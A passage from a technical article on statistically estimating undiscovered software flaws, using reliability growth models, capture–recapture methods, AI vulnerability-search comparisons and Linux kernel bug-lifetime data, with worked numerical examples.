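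The growth models therefore need a decline in finds, as the removal estimate does. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) warns that they may not give reasonable results when the data show no decline. They also assume steady searching, unless time is measured by effort, such as hours of testing.

Goel and Okumoto fitted their model to the first 26 bugs found in a US Navy system, over about 250 days, and estimated a total of 34. Testers later found eight more, which matched the estimate. Ó Ríordáin (2015), in *Tracking the distribution of bugs across software release versions*, refitted the model to the same 26 bugs and obtained a 95% range of 21 to 75. The lower end is below 26 because the model estimates an average total. With all 34 bugs, the range was still 25 to 48. The match was therefore partly luck, and the total of 34 includes only the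 bugs that testers had found by then.

### Letting fixes add flaws

"Imperfect debugging" models drop the assumption that every fix works. The simplest replaces the Jelinski–Moranda rate with

h · (N − q · (i − 1))

where q is the average net number of flaws that a fix removes. If one fix in ten fails and none adds a flaw, q is 0.9. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), which applies reliability models to outages of machine-learning services, calls this parameter the probability of imperfect debugging. The name is misleading, since a value of 1 gives back the model in which debugging is perfect.

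*New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019) has separate parameters for the chance that a fix removes its flaw and the chance that it introduces another, but only the difference between them enters the formula. The model therefore gives the same failure rate for fixes that work 90% of the time and add a flaw 10% of the time as for fixes that work 80% of the time and never add one.

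Even that difference can't be estimated from the finds alone. The rate above equals hq · (N/q − (i − 1)), which is the ordinary Jelinski–Moranda rate for a program with N/q flaws. The following three programs would therefore produce the same pattern of finds:

| Flaws at the start | Net flaws removed per fix | Chance of failure per flaw, per round | Finds expected in the end | Flaws left after 500 finds |
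|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.100 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 800 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 1,000 | 250 |

A team that assumes perfect fixes will estimate 1,000 flaws in every case. This is the right number of finds to expect, because it includes flaws that future fixes will introduce or fail to remove. But it can be up to twice the number of flaws present at the start. Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, notes the same problem in a broader family of models and sets the parameter to 1 instead of estimating it. To learn its real value, a team needs separate evidence, such as a record tracing new flaws to faulty fixes.

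Other models add flaws over time, regardless of how many fixes developers make. *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020) lists two by Yamada. In the first, the total number of flaws ever introduced grows exponentially, as N · e^(αt), and the expected finds are

F(t) = N · h · (e^(αt) − e^(−ht)) / (α + h)

In the second, the total grows by a constant αN per unit of time:

F(t) = N · (1 − e^(−ht)) · (1 − α/h) + αNt

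In this second model, the rate of finds starts at hN and approaches αN, the rate of births. The number of flaws left approaches αN/h. These limits are the continuous versions of B and B/p. Pham, Nordmann and Zhang's model divides the second model's formula by 1 + βe^(−ht) to allow for a slow start to the search.

Here the extra parameter α can be estimated, in principle, from the way the decline slows. Take the earlier program with 1,000 flaws, p at 0.1 and 50 births per round. Its first three rounds yield 100, 95 and 90.5 finds on average. The declines are 5 and 4.5, and their ratio, 0.9, equals 1 − p, so p is 0.1. The starting stock is then 100/0.1 = 1,000. The second round yields 95 finds, so 950 flaws were present. Since 900 of those were left over from the first round, the other 50 must be new.

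This calculation can't work with so few finds, because it depends on the difference between declines of 5 and 4.5, and chance would typically move that difference by about 24. More thorough searches make the pattern clearer. With p at 0.5, the declines would be 225 and 112.5.

The calculation also depends on p staying constant. The same three counts fit a program with no births if p rose from 0.100 to 0.106 and then to 0.112, which could easily happen as testers gained experience. If finds are level from the start, there is no decline to analyse. This happens in Yamada's second model when α equals h. The formula then reduces to F(t) = hNt, and the data identify only the product of h and N.

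### How well the curves predict

Researchers often compare growth models by how closely their curves match the recorded failures. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* describes several measures of fit, including the share of variation explained and scores that penalise extra parameters. None of them can distinguish the three programs in the table above, because their curves are identical. Predicting later failures is a harder test, but it still checks a model only against flaws that were found.

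Huynh's audit includes one such test, on 21 days of failures from an IBM program. A model fitted to the 30 failures of the first 14 days predicted 19.1 more in the following week, and 16 occurred. The error is well within chance variation, but assuming that failures would continue at the average rate of the first 14 days would have given a closer prediction, 15. Huynh also assumed perfect debugging, in which fixes add no flaws, so the result is no evidence for models in which they do.

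The same fitted curve implies an eventual total of about 99 failures, more than twice the 46 seen by day 21. The curve was still getting steeper at day 14 and began to flatten about half a day later, after the data used to fit it had ended. The estimated total therefore depends on a slowdown that was built into the model and that nobody had yet observed. Huynh also tested a procedure for inferring from failure counts how many times the true curve changes between steepening and flattening. In 200 simulated borderline cases, the procedure gave a single definite answer 22 times, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

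### Combining evidence across Firefox releases

A new release has few reports, so its own curve is hard to fit. Ó Ríordáin tried to improve the estimates by using information from other releases. He studied versions 5 to 25 of the Firefox web browser, which Mozilla mostly released six weeks apart, and compared three ways of applying the Goel–Okumoto model:

- The independent model estimated a separate total and discovery rate for each version.
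- The cumulative model assumed that every version had the same total and the same discovery rate, and updated its estimates as each version arrived.
- The hierarchical model gave each version its own values but assumed that they all came from a common distribution, so that a version with little data would borrow from the rest.

Ó Ríordáin compared the models with Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one model than under another. A factor above 20 usually counts as strong evidence. The hierarchical model beat the independent one by a factor of about 10²⁴⁰, and the cumulative model beat the hierarchical one by about 10¹³¹¹. He advised some caution because such factors are difficult to estimate with the simulation method he used. Caution seems right, since the cumulative model requires 21 different releases to have the same expected number of bugs.

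The estimates depended heavily on how missing version labels were handled. Only 1,959 of the bug reports named a version. Of these, 99 named version 10, and the model estimated a total of about 121 bugs for that version, which left only about 22 to be reported. Ó Ríordáin then assigned versions to the unlabelled reports, mainly by how close their dates were to each release, which brought the data set to 10,420 bugs. The estimate for version 10 rose to about 1,606.

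Changes in searching also affected the counts. Reports on version 10 came quickly at first, then steadily, sped up after its release and slowed sharply once version 11 came out. Ó Ríordáin attributed the final slowdown to people moving to the new version. Across all versions, reports fell roughly exponentially after release. He took this as support for the Goel–Okumoto model, since Mozilla rarely changed the code of a released version. But a loss of users could cause a similar decline even if most of the flaws remained.

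As a check, he drew curves from the common distribution, and they roughly matched the reports for all the versions. He had fitted the model to these same versions, so the check doesn't show how well the model would predict the next one.

None of the three models tracks a flaw across releases. If a bug had existed since version 8 but was first reported in version 12, it would count only towards version 12. The estimated total for a version is therefore the number of bugs that people will eventually report first against it, which differs from the number it contains.

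Ó Ríordáin counted only the first report of each bug, though he noted that some Firefox bugs had been open for more than four years, which gave people plenty of time to find them again. The duplicate reports he left out were rediscoveries, and they could have provided evidence about p that the first reports lacked.

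## Obtaining rediscoveries despite fast patching

A team can patch every flaw within days and still learn how often searchers find the same flaws. To do this, it needs either a second search that ends before the flaws are patched or a copy of the software that stays unpatched.

### Two searches of a frozen copy

The cleanest method is to freeze one version, give it to two teams at once, and patch the live product as soon as either team reports a flaw. The frozen version stays unpatched, so both teams search the same set of flaws.

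This approach requires a second search that partly repeats the first. In the earlier example with 60 and 50 finds, the second team added only 35 new flaws. The estimate depends on the 15 repeats, so the teams should not split the code to avoid them. Neither team should see the other's reports, or indirect signs of them such as a patch in a public repository, until both have finished.

Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggested hiring three or more independent penetration testers, who are paid to break into a system, to attack the same target. He also passed on advice from a 1993 study of design reviews to group flaws by how hard they are to find and estimate each group separately. For the earlier program with 100 easy and 100 hard flaws, the ordinary formula gave 143. The two searches find 50 and 40 easy flaws, with 20 shared, which gives an estimate of 100. They find 10 hard flaws each,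 with 1 shared, which also gives 100. The total of 200 is correct, but half of it depends on a single shared find. With two shared finds, the estimate for the hard group would be 50, and with none it would be infinite.

The two searches can also be months apart if the team keeps an unpatched test copy. This can be the old version or the current version with recent fixes removed. The modified current version is closer to the current code but takes more work to build. A known crash in either copy may still block access to other flaws, and the estimate then leaves those flaws out.

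Searchers who have read about the fixes are a bigger problem. In the example, if the second team recognised ten more known flaws from published patches, it would have 60 finds with 25 shared, and the estimate would drop from 200 to 144. AI searchers may know about the fixes from training. Stenberg notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that AI models have trained for years on the code of curl, the widely used data-transfer program whose development he leads.

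### Withheld and planted flaws

Leaving known flaws unfixed, as in the review method described earlier, can also produce rediscoveries, provided the next team does not see the list of them. If the code is already in use, this puts users at risk, because someone else may find the same flaws before they are fixed. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* describes one such parallel discovery, in May 2026, of flaws that could give an ordinary user full control of a Linux system.

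Most teams would therefore leave only minor flaws unpatched, which can bias the estimate. Suppose a version has 200 flaws, 40 of them minor ones that the team deliberately left unpatched, and the next search finds 50 flaws. Because searchers pay less attention to minor flaws, they report only 6 of the 40 instead of the expected 10. The team then estimates 40 × 50 / 6 ≈ 333 flaws instead of 200. Leaving flaws unpatched in a test copy exposes nobody, so the team can include serious ones.

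A team can also plant flaws to measure the rate at which testers find them, as Leverett and colleagues mention. If a team plants 40 in a test copy and searchers report 10 of them and 50 real flaws, the capture probability is about 10/40 = 0.25 and the number of real flaws is 50/0.25 = 200. No real flaw has to be found twice, so this works even for a team with no record of earlier finds.

It is difficult to write planted flaws that are as hard to find as real ones. If they were easier to find and searchers found 20 of the 40, the estimate would be only 100 real flaws. The estimate is also imprecise with so few planted flaws. Finding 10 of 40 is compatible with capture probabilities from about 14% to 40%, and so with about 124 to 352 real flaws. Planting old flaws that developers have already fixed is more realistic, but searchers may have read about them.

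### Duplicates that arrive before the fix

Popular projects receive rediscoveries without arranging for them. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg KH (2026) wrote that Linux kernel maintainers were getting reports of the same issue from different groups within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Using these duplicates takes almost no effort if staff log each report's date, reporter, tool and version.

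The number of duplicate reports depends on how long each flaw stays open. Suppose outside searchers report a known flaw once every ten days on average. If developers fix it in two days, the chance of a duplicate is 18%. If they take ten days, it is 63%. A project that speeds up its patching will therefore see fewer duplicates even if the number of hidden flaws hasn't changed. Conversely, when the curl project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026, Stenberg (2026) expected unusually many duplicates among the reports that had queued up. Counting duplicates per day that a flaw was open adjusts for these differences, but the count still covers only flaws that somebody found, which tend to be the easier ones to find.

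A report that arrives after the fix can also count as a rediscovery, if the reporter was searching a version that still had the flaw and didn't know about the fix. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) quotes a post in which Torvalds, who leads kernel development, complains that people spend their time replying that a bug "was already fixed a week/month ago". These reports waste maintainers' time, but each may be a usable rediscovery.

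Disclosure rules also affect how many duplicate reports are filed. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, tells people to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Torvalds argued that a private list makes duplication worse because reporters can't see one another's reports. When reports are public, some people will check them and not file a duplicate. An analyst who overlooked the policy change would mistake the drop in duplicates for evidence that more flaws remain undiscovered.

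### Pollock's robust design

In 1982 Kenneth Pollock proposed a study plan for animals that also suits software released in versions. Trappers work in widely spaced periods, such as one week a month, and trap several times within each. The population barely changes during the week, so its size can be estimated with closed-population formulas. An open-population model is then used to estimate survival from one period to the next, and subtracting the estimated survivors from the next period's population gives the number of births. Ecologists call this the robust design because it handles differences in how easily animals are caught better than the Jolly–Seber method does. For software, each version is a period, and parallel searches of a frozen copy replace the repeated trapping.

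| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the first search | 60 | 48 |
| Found by the second search | 50 | 40 |
| Found by both | 15 | 12 |
| Different flaws found | 95 | 76 |
| Estimated stock | 60 × 50 / 15 = 200 | 48 × 40 / 12 = 160 |

Suppose retests show that 57 of the 95 known flaws from version A are still present in version B. Survival is 57/95 = 0.6, so about 120 of A's 200 flaws remain. The other 40 in version B are births:

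B = 160 − 0.6 · 200 = 40

A team that cannot retest can estimate survival from its searches of version B, in which it found 76 of an estimated 160 flaws, or 47.5%. If it rediscovered 27 of the 95 known flaws, or 28.4%, survival is 0.284/0.475, or about 0.6 again. Montana State University's *The Robust Design* uses this division for the last interval of a study, where the Jolly–Seber method cannot separate survival from capture probability. The team therefore has an estimate for version B as soon as it has searched that version.

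Both calculations apply the survival rate of known flaws to all 200 flaws in version A. This is valid only if every flaw, known or unknown, had the same chance of lasting until version B, which Montana State University lists among the design's assumptions. General rewriting may roughly satisfy this assumption, but patching does not. Suppose the 38 missing flaws disappeared only because developers patched what searchers had reported, and nothing removed any of the 105 unknown flaws. Then 57 + 105 = 162 old flaws remain, which accounts for all of the estimated 160 in version B, so births are about zero instead of 40.

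The team should therefore treat deliberately patched flaws as losses on capture. If developers patched 20 of the 95 and 45 of the other 75 are still present, survival is 45/75 = 0.6. Applying that rate to the 180 flaws left after patching gives 108 survivors, so births are 52.

If developers patch all 95, the team has no known flaws left for measuring how many survive. But it still has both stock estimates, since each comes from parallel searches of a single version. At most 105 of the 160 flaws in version B can be old, so at least 55 are new. To narrow this, the team can check whether the 76 flaws it found in version B are also in the saved copy of version A. If 30 are, about 63 of the 160 flaws are old and 97 are new, assuming old and new flaws are equally easy to find.

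Births remain the least certain result. The standard errors of the two stock estimates are about 37 and 33, so the 40 births in the first calculation have a standard error of about 41. The true number could easily be zero or 100. Montana State University recommends using the same closed model in every period, so that any errors go in the same direction. If both stock estimates were 20% too low, the team would get 32 births, but if only version B's were 20% too low, it would get 8.

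Nichols, Pollock and Hines, in *The Use of a Robust Capture-Recapture Design in Small Mammal Population Studies*, tried the design on meadow voles in Maryland. They trapped for up to five days in each of six months and caught 312 voles a total of 1,809 times. In the four months when both methods gave an estimate, the Jolly–Seber estimate was 3% to 23% below the closed-population estimate, even though its average capture probability was 0.91. They preferred the closed-population estimates despite their larger standard errors, because some voles were clearly easier to catch than others and the closed model allowed for this.

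Two searches per version are too few for such a model. Nichols and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of five trapping days per period and say the design's main problem is the effort it requires. They suggest that ecologists who trap for two or three days every fortnight could trap for five days once a month instead. A software team could similarly replace its weekly scans with several different scans of each major release.

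AI has made searching for flaws cheap, but people still have to check the findings. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes the security company Contrast Security on a $315 scan that produced 3,560 findings in a large business application. Reviewing them at half an hour each cost $128,000.

### Three AI models and 121 findings

The security company Echo ran a parallel search in 2026 with three AI models: GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic. According to IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), which carries Echo's announcement, the models searched three open-source projects for a total of about $355 and raised 446 potential findings. Mitchell's *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (2026) explains that Echo removed repeats, false positives,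 documented behaviour and code that an attacker couldn't reach. This left 121 distinct potential issues, of which 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

These counts give a rough figure for what all three missed. If each model had the same chance p of finding any flaw, the number found by exactly two models divided by the number found by exactly one would be p/(1 − p) on average. Here it is 20/100, so p is 1/6, and all three models would miss a given flaw 58% of the time. With f1 flaws found once and f2 found twice in three searches, the estimated number missed is

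f1² / (3 · f2) = 100² / (3 · 20) ≈ 167

and the total is 121 + 167 = 288. The statistician Anne Chao developed this kind of estimate in 1987 as a lower bound for cases in which some animals are easier to catch than others. Flaws found twice are disproportionately easy ones, so the formula makes the searches look more thorough than they were and gives too few missed flaws.

That reasoning requires all the findings to be real. Echo tried to exploit the 55 that the models had rated High or Critical. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports that 31 kept a severe rating, 11 worked but did less damage than the model had said, and 13 did not work. If a similar share of the single-model findings were false, about 24 of the 100, and all the shared ones were real, the estimated total would fall from 288 to about 193. The failure rate is uncertain,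 because GLM-5.3 wrote the exploits and may have failed on some real flaws. A team that wants to correct its estimate for false findings should check a random sample, not just the most promising ones. *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (Help Net Security) reports that reviewers confirmed 1,726 of 1,900 findings from an Anthropic project, but the 1,900 were probably not a random sample of the roughly 23,000 candidates, so the same rate may not apply to the rest.

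Pooling three projects weakens the bound in another way. Suppose the projects had 60, 30 and 10 of the 100 single finds, and 4, 8 and 8 of the 20 double finds. Separate calculations would give about 300, 38 and 4 missed flaws, or 342 in all, compared with 167 from the pooled counts. Maintainers also can't tell from the pooled figure how many flaws their own project has.

The bound can even be too high if some searches are much more thorough than others. For example, if 300 flaws are equally easy to find, and one search finds 40% of them while two others find 10% each, then on average about 130 flaws turn up once, 23 twice and one three times. The formula then gives a total of 393. Echo's models probably weren't equally thorough, since Mythos had the most validated findings overall while GPT-5.6 Sol led on one project.

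The models may also have specialised. One flaw was found only by Mythos. According to Saggie, the Echo researcher whom Smith quotes, GLM-5.3 never opened the relevant code, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked at it but was searching for a different kind of attack. Searches that concentrate on different places overlap less than independent ones would, which raises the estimate. But each model ran only once per project, so some of the disagreement may be chance. Even the ten identical runs on Pillow described earlier produced different findings each time.

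Other models have shown similarly little overlap. In SRLabs' *Beyond Fable*, four models between them reported 53 categories of vulnerability in two codebases, but only two categories were reported by all four. These findings were also unvalidated, and one model searched only one of the codebases.

### Why Linux maintainers see so many duplicates

Echo's result seems to conflict with what kernel maintainers report. Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), said that the kernel security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and five to ten a day in 2026. He said that most reports were now correct and that different people were reporting the same bugs daily, which had never happened before. Tarreau (2026) told Torvalds in *Documentation* that by May there were up to three reports of the same issue within two days. Torvalds blamed "different people finding the same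 things with the same tools".

The number of people searching is part of the explanation. If 100 people each have an independent 2% chance of finding a given flaw, at least two of them will find it about 60% of the time, even though any two people's lists barely overlap. The duplicates would then be good news, since only 13% of the flaws would remain unfound.

But people who use the same tool don't find flaws independently. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and a popular tool can detect only 100 of them. Two teams run it, and each finds 60 of the 100, with 36 in common. The estimate is 60 × 60 / 36 = 100, which is the number of flaws the tool can detect. If 50 more teams run it, they will keep finding the same 100 and miss the other 900. Frequent duplicates may therefore mean only that people have found nearly everything the tool can detect.

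A search by another method can expose this. If it finds 5% of all 1,000 flaws, regardless of whether the tool can detect them, it will find 50, about 3 of which are on the first team's list of 60. These two lists give an estimate of 60 × 50 / 3 = 1,000. Getting 100 from one pair of searches and 1,000 from another strongly suggests dependence, although a team would want more than 3 shared finds before trusting the larger figure. This is a reason to choose Geer's three testers for their different methods.

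However, people using the same tool do not always search in the same way. Tarreau found from using such tools that how the user interacts with them matters, and that luck matters even more. A person who guides a model well may find flaws that others using the same model miss.

### What curl's reports leave out

In May 2026 curl was receiving reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026). Yet Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Mythos found only one low-severity bug in curl that mattered that month, along with several false positives. A security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits then searched for a week and found 22 issues, of which the project had confirmed one as a vulnerability by 12 June (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 2026). In October the project prepared a single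 release with fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, and by mid-November it had confirmed 81 for the year. Some of the later ones may have been in new code, but the poor result in May clearly did not mean that curl was nearly free of flaws.

In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Maintainers confirmed 5, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected 4. To make an estimate, the team would have to decide whether to count 5 flaws or 41, and apply the same rule all year. But the project has been gradually raising its threshold for calling something a low-severity vulnerability.

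Even a consistent count would not show the overlap, which is the number of problems that two searches both find. Stenberg thought that others would probably have found and reported the same problems if Anthropic had not. A second search of the same version could test this. If it found 30 problems, including 12 of the 41, the estimated total would be 41 × 30 / 12, or about 103. But Stenberg posted the 45 reports as public issues, so a later searcher who had seen them would no longer be independent.

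### Users as the second search

Bucholz and Laplante (2009), in *A dynamic capture-recapture model for software defect prediction*, extended capture–recapture to released software by using defect reports from users. Their method needs no expert inspectors, and they consider it particularly suitable for open-source projects. Collecting the data takes little extra work because the reports arrive anyway, but users run many versions, so the team must record which version each report concerns.

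Users also run into different flaws from those that searchers look for. Stenberg observes that AI tools tend to identify problems that no user ever ran into. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that users often encounter and 100 obscure ones. Users report 50 of the common flaws and 5 of the obscure ones, while an AI search finds 10 common flaws and 40 obscure ones. If the finds are otherwise independent, the two lists share about 7 flaws, and the estimate is 55 × 50 / 7 = 393, nearly twice the true 200. Comparing two such groups of users instead gives an underestimate of 120, because they share about 25 flaws, mostly common ones.

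## Measuring how software gains and loses flaws

The Jolly–Seber method and the robust design both estimate births by subtraction, and births are usually their least precise estimate. Developers can also count births directly. Version-control systems such as Git keep every commit (a single saved change to the code), so once searchers have found a flaw, developers can look up the commit that introduced it.

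### Tracing a found flaw to its origin

The best-known automatic method for dating when a flaw was introduced is SZZ, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller introduced in 2005. It takes the lines that a fix changed and finds the earlier commits that last altered them. If a fix changes several lines, those commits may have different dates. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) applied SZZ to 549 patched Android vulnerabilities and calculated a minimum and a maximum lifetime for each. The minimums mostly fell between 300 and 800 days and the maximums between 700 and 2,200. Some of that gap is noise, because SZZ can trace a flaw to an old comment that the fix happened to delete. It also cannot trace a flaw when the fix only adds a missing check.

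Linux developers do much of the tracing by hand. When they fix a bug, they can add a "Fixes:" tag that names the commit that introduced it, a convention that Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?* credits to the kernel developer Dan Carpenter. The person who wrote the fix usually understands the bug, so the tags should date bugs more accurately than SZZ does, but many fixes lack one. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) found that only about 28% of the about 448,000 kernel commits that mentioned fixing something had a tag.

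Other studies date flaws by release. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025), which covers a large archive of Java libraries, dated each vulnerability from the first release that contained it to the earliest later release without it. This method misses any vulnerability that comes back. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) relied on notices that a flaw affects "version X and earlier", and reported that vulnerabilities typically go undetected for 218 weeks. It warned that this figure is probably too high, since a flaw often enters the code well after the earliest version the notice covers.

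Running a saved test on old versions is slower than using SZZ, but it shows more directly when the failure first became possible. SZZ finds when someone wrote the faulty line, which may be earlier if a later change exposed the mistake. An open-population estimate needs the date when the failure became possible.

### Recent flaws that nobody has found yet

Analysts can trace only the flaws that have been found, which distorts the recent part of any such record. Suppose developers introduce 100 flaws in each year from 2022 to 2025. Searchers find 40 of each year's flaws in the year they are introduced, 20 in the second year, 12 in the third and 8 in the fourth. The other 20 stay hidden for longer. At the end of 2025, an analyst dates every flaw found so far, counting those found in their first year as half a year old when found, those found in their second as one and a half, and so on.

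| Year introduced | Found in 2022 | Found in 2023 | Found in 2024 | Found in 2025 | Total | Average age when found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 80 | 1.35 years |
| 2023 | | 40 | 20 | 12 | 72 | 1.11 years |
| 2024 | | | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0.83 years |
| 2025 | | | | 40 | 40 | 0.50 years |

The number of flaws introduced seems to have halved, and flaws seem to last little more than a third as long as they used to, although neither has changed. They only seem to have changed because the table can include a flaw introduced in 2025 only if someone found it within a year. Statisticians call this right truncation.

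The usual correction uses older flaws to estimate how many recent ones are still to be found. Actuaries call it the chain ladder and use it for insurance claims that arrive late. Together, the flaws found from 2022, 2023 and 2024 numbered 120 after their first year and 180 after their second, so the count grows by a factor of 1.5. The next two factors are 144/120 = 1.2 and 80/72 = 1.11. The corrected number for 2025 is 40 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.11, or 80. The corrected numbers for 2023 and 2024 are also 80, so the false decline disappears. These estimates are still below the true number, 100, because no group is old enough to show how many flaws take more than four years to find.

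The correction also assumes that searching stays equally effective over time. If better tools had doubled all the finds in 2025, the last column would be 16, 24, 40 and 80, and the same calculation would give 212 births for 2025. The extra finds in older code raise the growth factors, which multiply a 2025 count that has already doubled.

Known flaws that have not yet been fixed pose a different problem. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, studied 6,464 kernel vulnerabilities across six long-supported versions, which receive fixes at different times. To allow for fixes still to come, they used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which multiplies together the shares of flaws that remain unfixed through each period. For example, if developers fix 40 of 100 known flaws in the first year, 60% remain unfixed. If only 40 of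 those 60 have been observed for a second year, and developers fix 10 of them, 75% remain unfixed through that year. The estimated share still unfixed after two years is 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%.

Przymus and colleagues found that newer kernels received fixes sooner, while severity scores made almost no difference. Their method accounts for censoring by including unfixed flaws for as long as they have been observed. It can't correct for truncation, because undiscovered vulnerabilities have no records.

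### How long vulnerabilities last

An early study, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006), traced vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and fifteen releases of the operating system OpenBSD. About 62% were in the code when the study period began, and those had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos and colleagues accepted that automatically estimated dates are often wrong for single vulnerabilities but argued that the errors largely average out over many. They put the average lifetime at around four years, ranging from about two for the Chromium browser to about seven for the encryption library OpenSSL.

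Comparisons of bug lifespans between groups of projects need care because a bug can't be older than the project it is in. A sample with more young projects would have a shorter median lifespan even if nobody searched any faster. This could affect a comparison proposed in a 2023 paper. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* measured the lifespans of 8,048 issues found by OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously tests open-source programs with generated inputs. It proposed to treat a median below 438 days as a sign that fuzzing finds bugs sooner. That benchmark was the median of project medians for security bugs in a 2017 study by Li and Paxson.

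Qu's kernel data show how easily truncation can look like progress. Qu matched 125,183 bugs to the commits that introduced them and found an average lifetime of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7. Race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of events, lasted 5.1 years on average. Grouped by year of introduction, the bugs seem to disappear faster and faster:

| Year introduced | 2010 | 2014 | 2018 | 2022 |
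|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found so far | 1,033 | 3,991 | 11,334 | 11,090 |
| Average lifetime in years | 9.9 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Share found within a year | 0% | 31% | 54% | 69% |

Qu points out that a bug from 2022 cannot yet have lasted ten years, and treats the last row as a fairer comparison that shows real improvement. That row has the same problem, because its shares count only the bugs found so far. In the invented example, the corresponding share rises from 50% for 2022 (40 of 80) to 100% for 2025, even though nothing improved.

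The figures for 2010 are also suspect. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) reports that only 4% of kernel commits carried a "Fixes:" tag in 2015, compared with 15–18% from 2019 to 2025. If the tag was also rare in 2010 and 2011, the data omit most bugs that developers introduced and fixed in those years, and long-lived bugs make up most of what remains. Searchers may well have become faster at finding bugs, but the table exaggerates the change at both ends of the period.

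Qu's average was 2.8 years for bugs fixed in 2025 alone, which Qu considered too high because old bugs skewed it. In the invented example, though, the flaws found in 2025 have an average age of 1.35 years, which is correct for flaws found within four years. The average for the whole record is only 1.02 years, because it includes recent groups whose slower-to-find flaws haven't been found yet. The average from a single year of fixes is reliable when the rate of new flaws and the search effort are steady. A sudden search through old code would make it too high.

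### The search through old kernel code in 2026

Such a search happened in 2026. Beale counts how often later commits repair an earlier one, using fixed windows to avoid the missing-flaws problem. For a 180-day window, he includes only commits at least 180 days old and divides the number of repairs made within the window by the number of commits, including those with no known flaw. By this measure, fixes received an average of 0.049 to 0.055 further fixes each in every year from 2018 to 2023.

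In 2026, repairs to code more than six months old rose, reaching about three times the normal rate for code of that age by the third quarter, after adjusting for more complete tagging. In the six months to September, ordinary code from one to four years old received 2.5 to 3 times the usual number of fixes, and code from five to ten years old received roughly 4 to 6 times. The median age of bugs behind security fixes rose from 3.1–3.4 years to 4.9 years.

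When people searched code from 2016 harder in 2026, they found more flaws in it. This means that earlier counts of the flaws introduced in 2016 were too low, not that developers wrote worse code that year. Growth factors calculated from data before 2026 are now too low even for old code, because so many of its flaws were still undiscovered.

Beale notes that the repair rates from before 2026, like the flat discovery counts described earlier, are consistent with either a few flaws or a great many. The 2026 rates don't determine the total either. An exponential curve, a straight line and a curve that levels off fit them about equally well, but imply repair rates of about 25, 8 and 5 times normal, respectively, by the end of 2027.

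Recent security fixes seem to have improved. Those made in 2025 were followed by an average of 0.044 further fixes within 90 days, compared with 0.025 for those made from May to August 2026. The newer fixes may be better or easier to get right, but people may also have been too busy with old code to check them. If so, Beale expects the missing repairs to appear within one or two years.

### Different kinds of birth and death

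Even a correctly dated flaw can have entered the product in several ways, and some departures leave no trace.

| Change | Effect on the stock | What the commit record shows |
|---|---|---|
| New code | Adds flaws | The introducing commit, once someone finds the flaw |
| Faulty fix | Adds a flaw while repairing another | An earlier fix as the introducing commit |
| Updated dependency | Adds flaws from an outside library | A new version number in the product, with the faulty line in the library's history |
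| Code made reachable | Turns an old mistake into a flaw | Often the old commit, which makes the birth look too early |
| Deliberate fix | Removes a known flaw | The fix and its date |
| Rewrite | Removes known and unknown flaws | The new code, but not the unknown flaws that went |
| Deleted feature | Removes known and unknown flaws | The deletion, but not how many flaws went with it |

For dependencies, the relevant date is when the product adopted the faulty version. If a company updates a library in 2025 and the update contains a mistake from 2019, its product gained that flaw in 2025.

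In the kernel data, ordinary commits from 2021–2025 received an average of 0.124 repairs each within two years, and fixes received 0.077. But ordinary commits are much larger, averaging 48 lines against about 15 for fixes. Beale estimates that fixes need about 1.14 times as many repairs as ordinary commits of the same size and age. Small fixes are safer than large ones. Those of one or two lines received an average of 0.023 repairs within two years, compared with 0.351 for those of 81 to 160 lines.

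When developers have to repair an earlier fix, that fix may have introduced a new flaw or failed to fully remove the original one. Beale does not separate the two cases, but he cites Li and Paxson's estimate that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and 5% introduced a new problem. For 1,000 fixes, that is about 50 births and 70 flaws wrongly recorded as gone. Counting all 120 as births would more than double the number of new flaws attributed to faulty fixes.

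Qu describes two examples from netfilter, the part of Linux that filters network traffic. In 2006, a developer fixed a deadlock but introduced a new flaw, a memory leak that lasted 19 years. In 2024, another developer added a missing check, but it didn't cover every path through the code, so the old flaw survived and a researcher found a way around the check a year later.

In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found three common causes of failed kernel fixes. Developers were misled by the symptoms of a crash, overlooked similar code elsewhere, or made a new error. Only the third cause introduces a new flaw.

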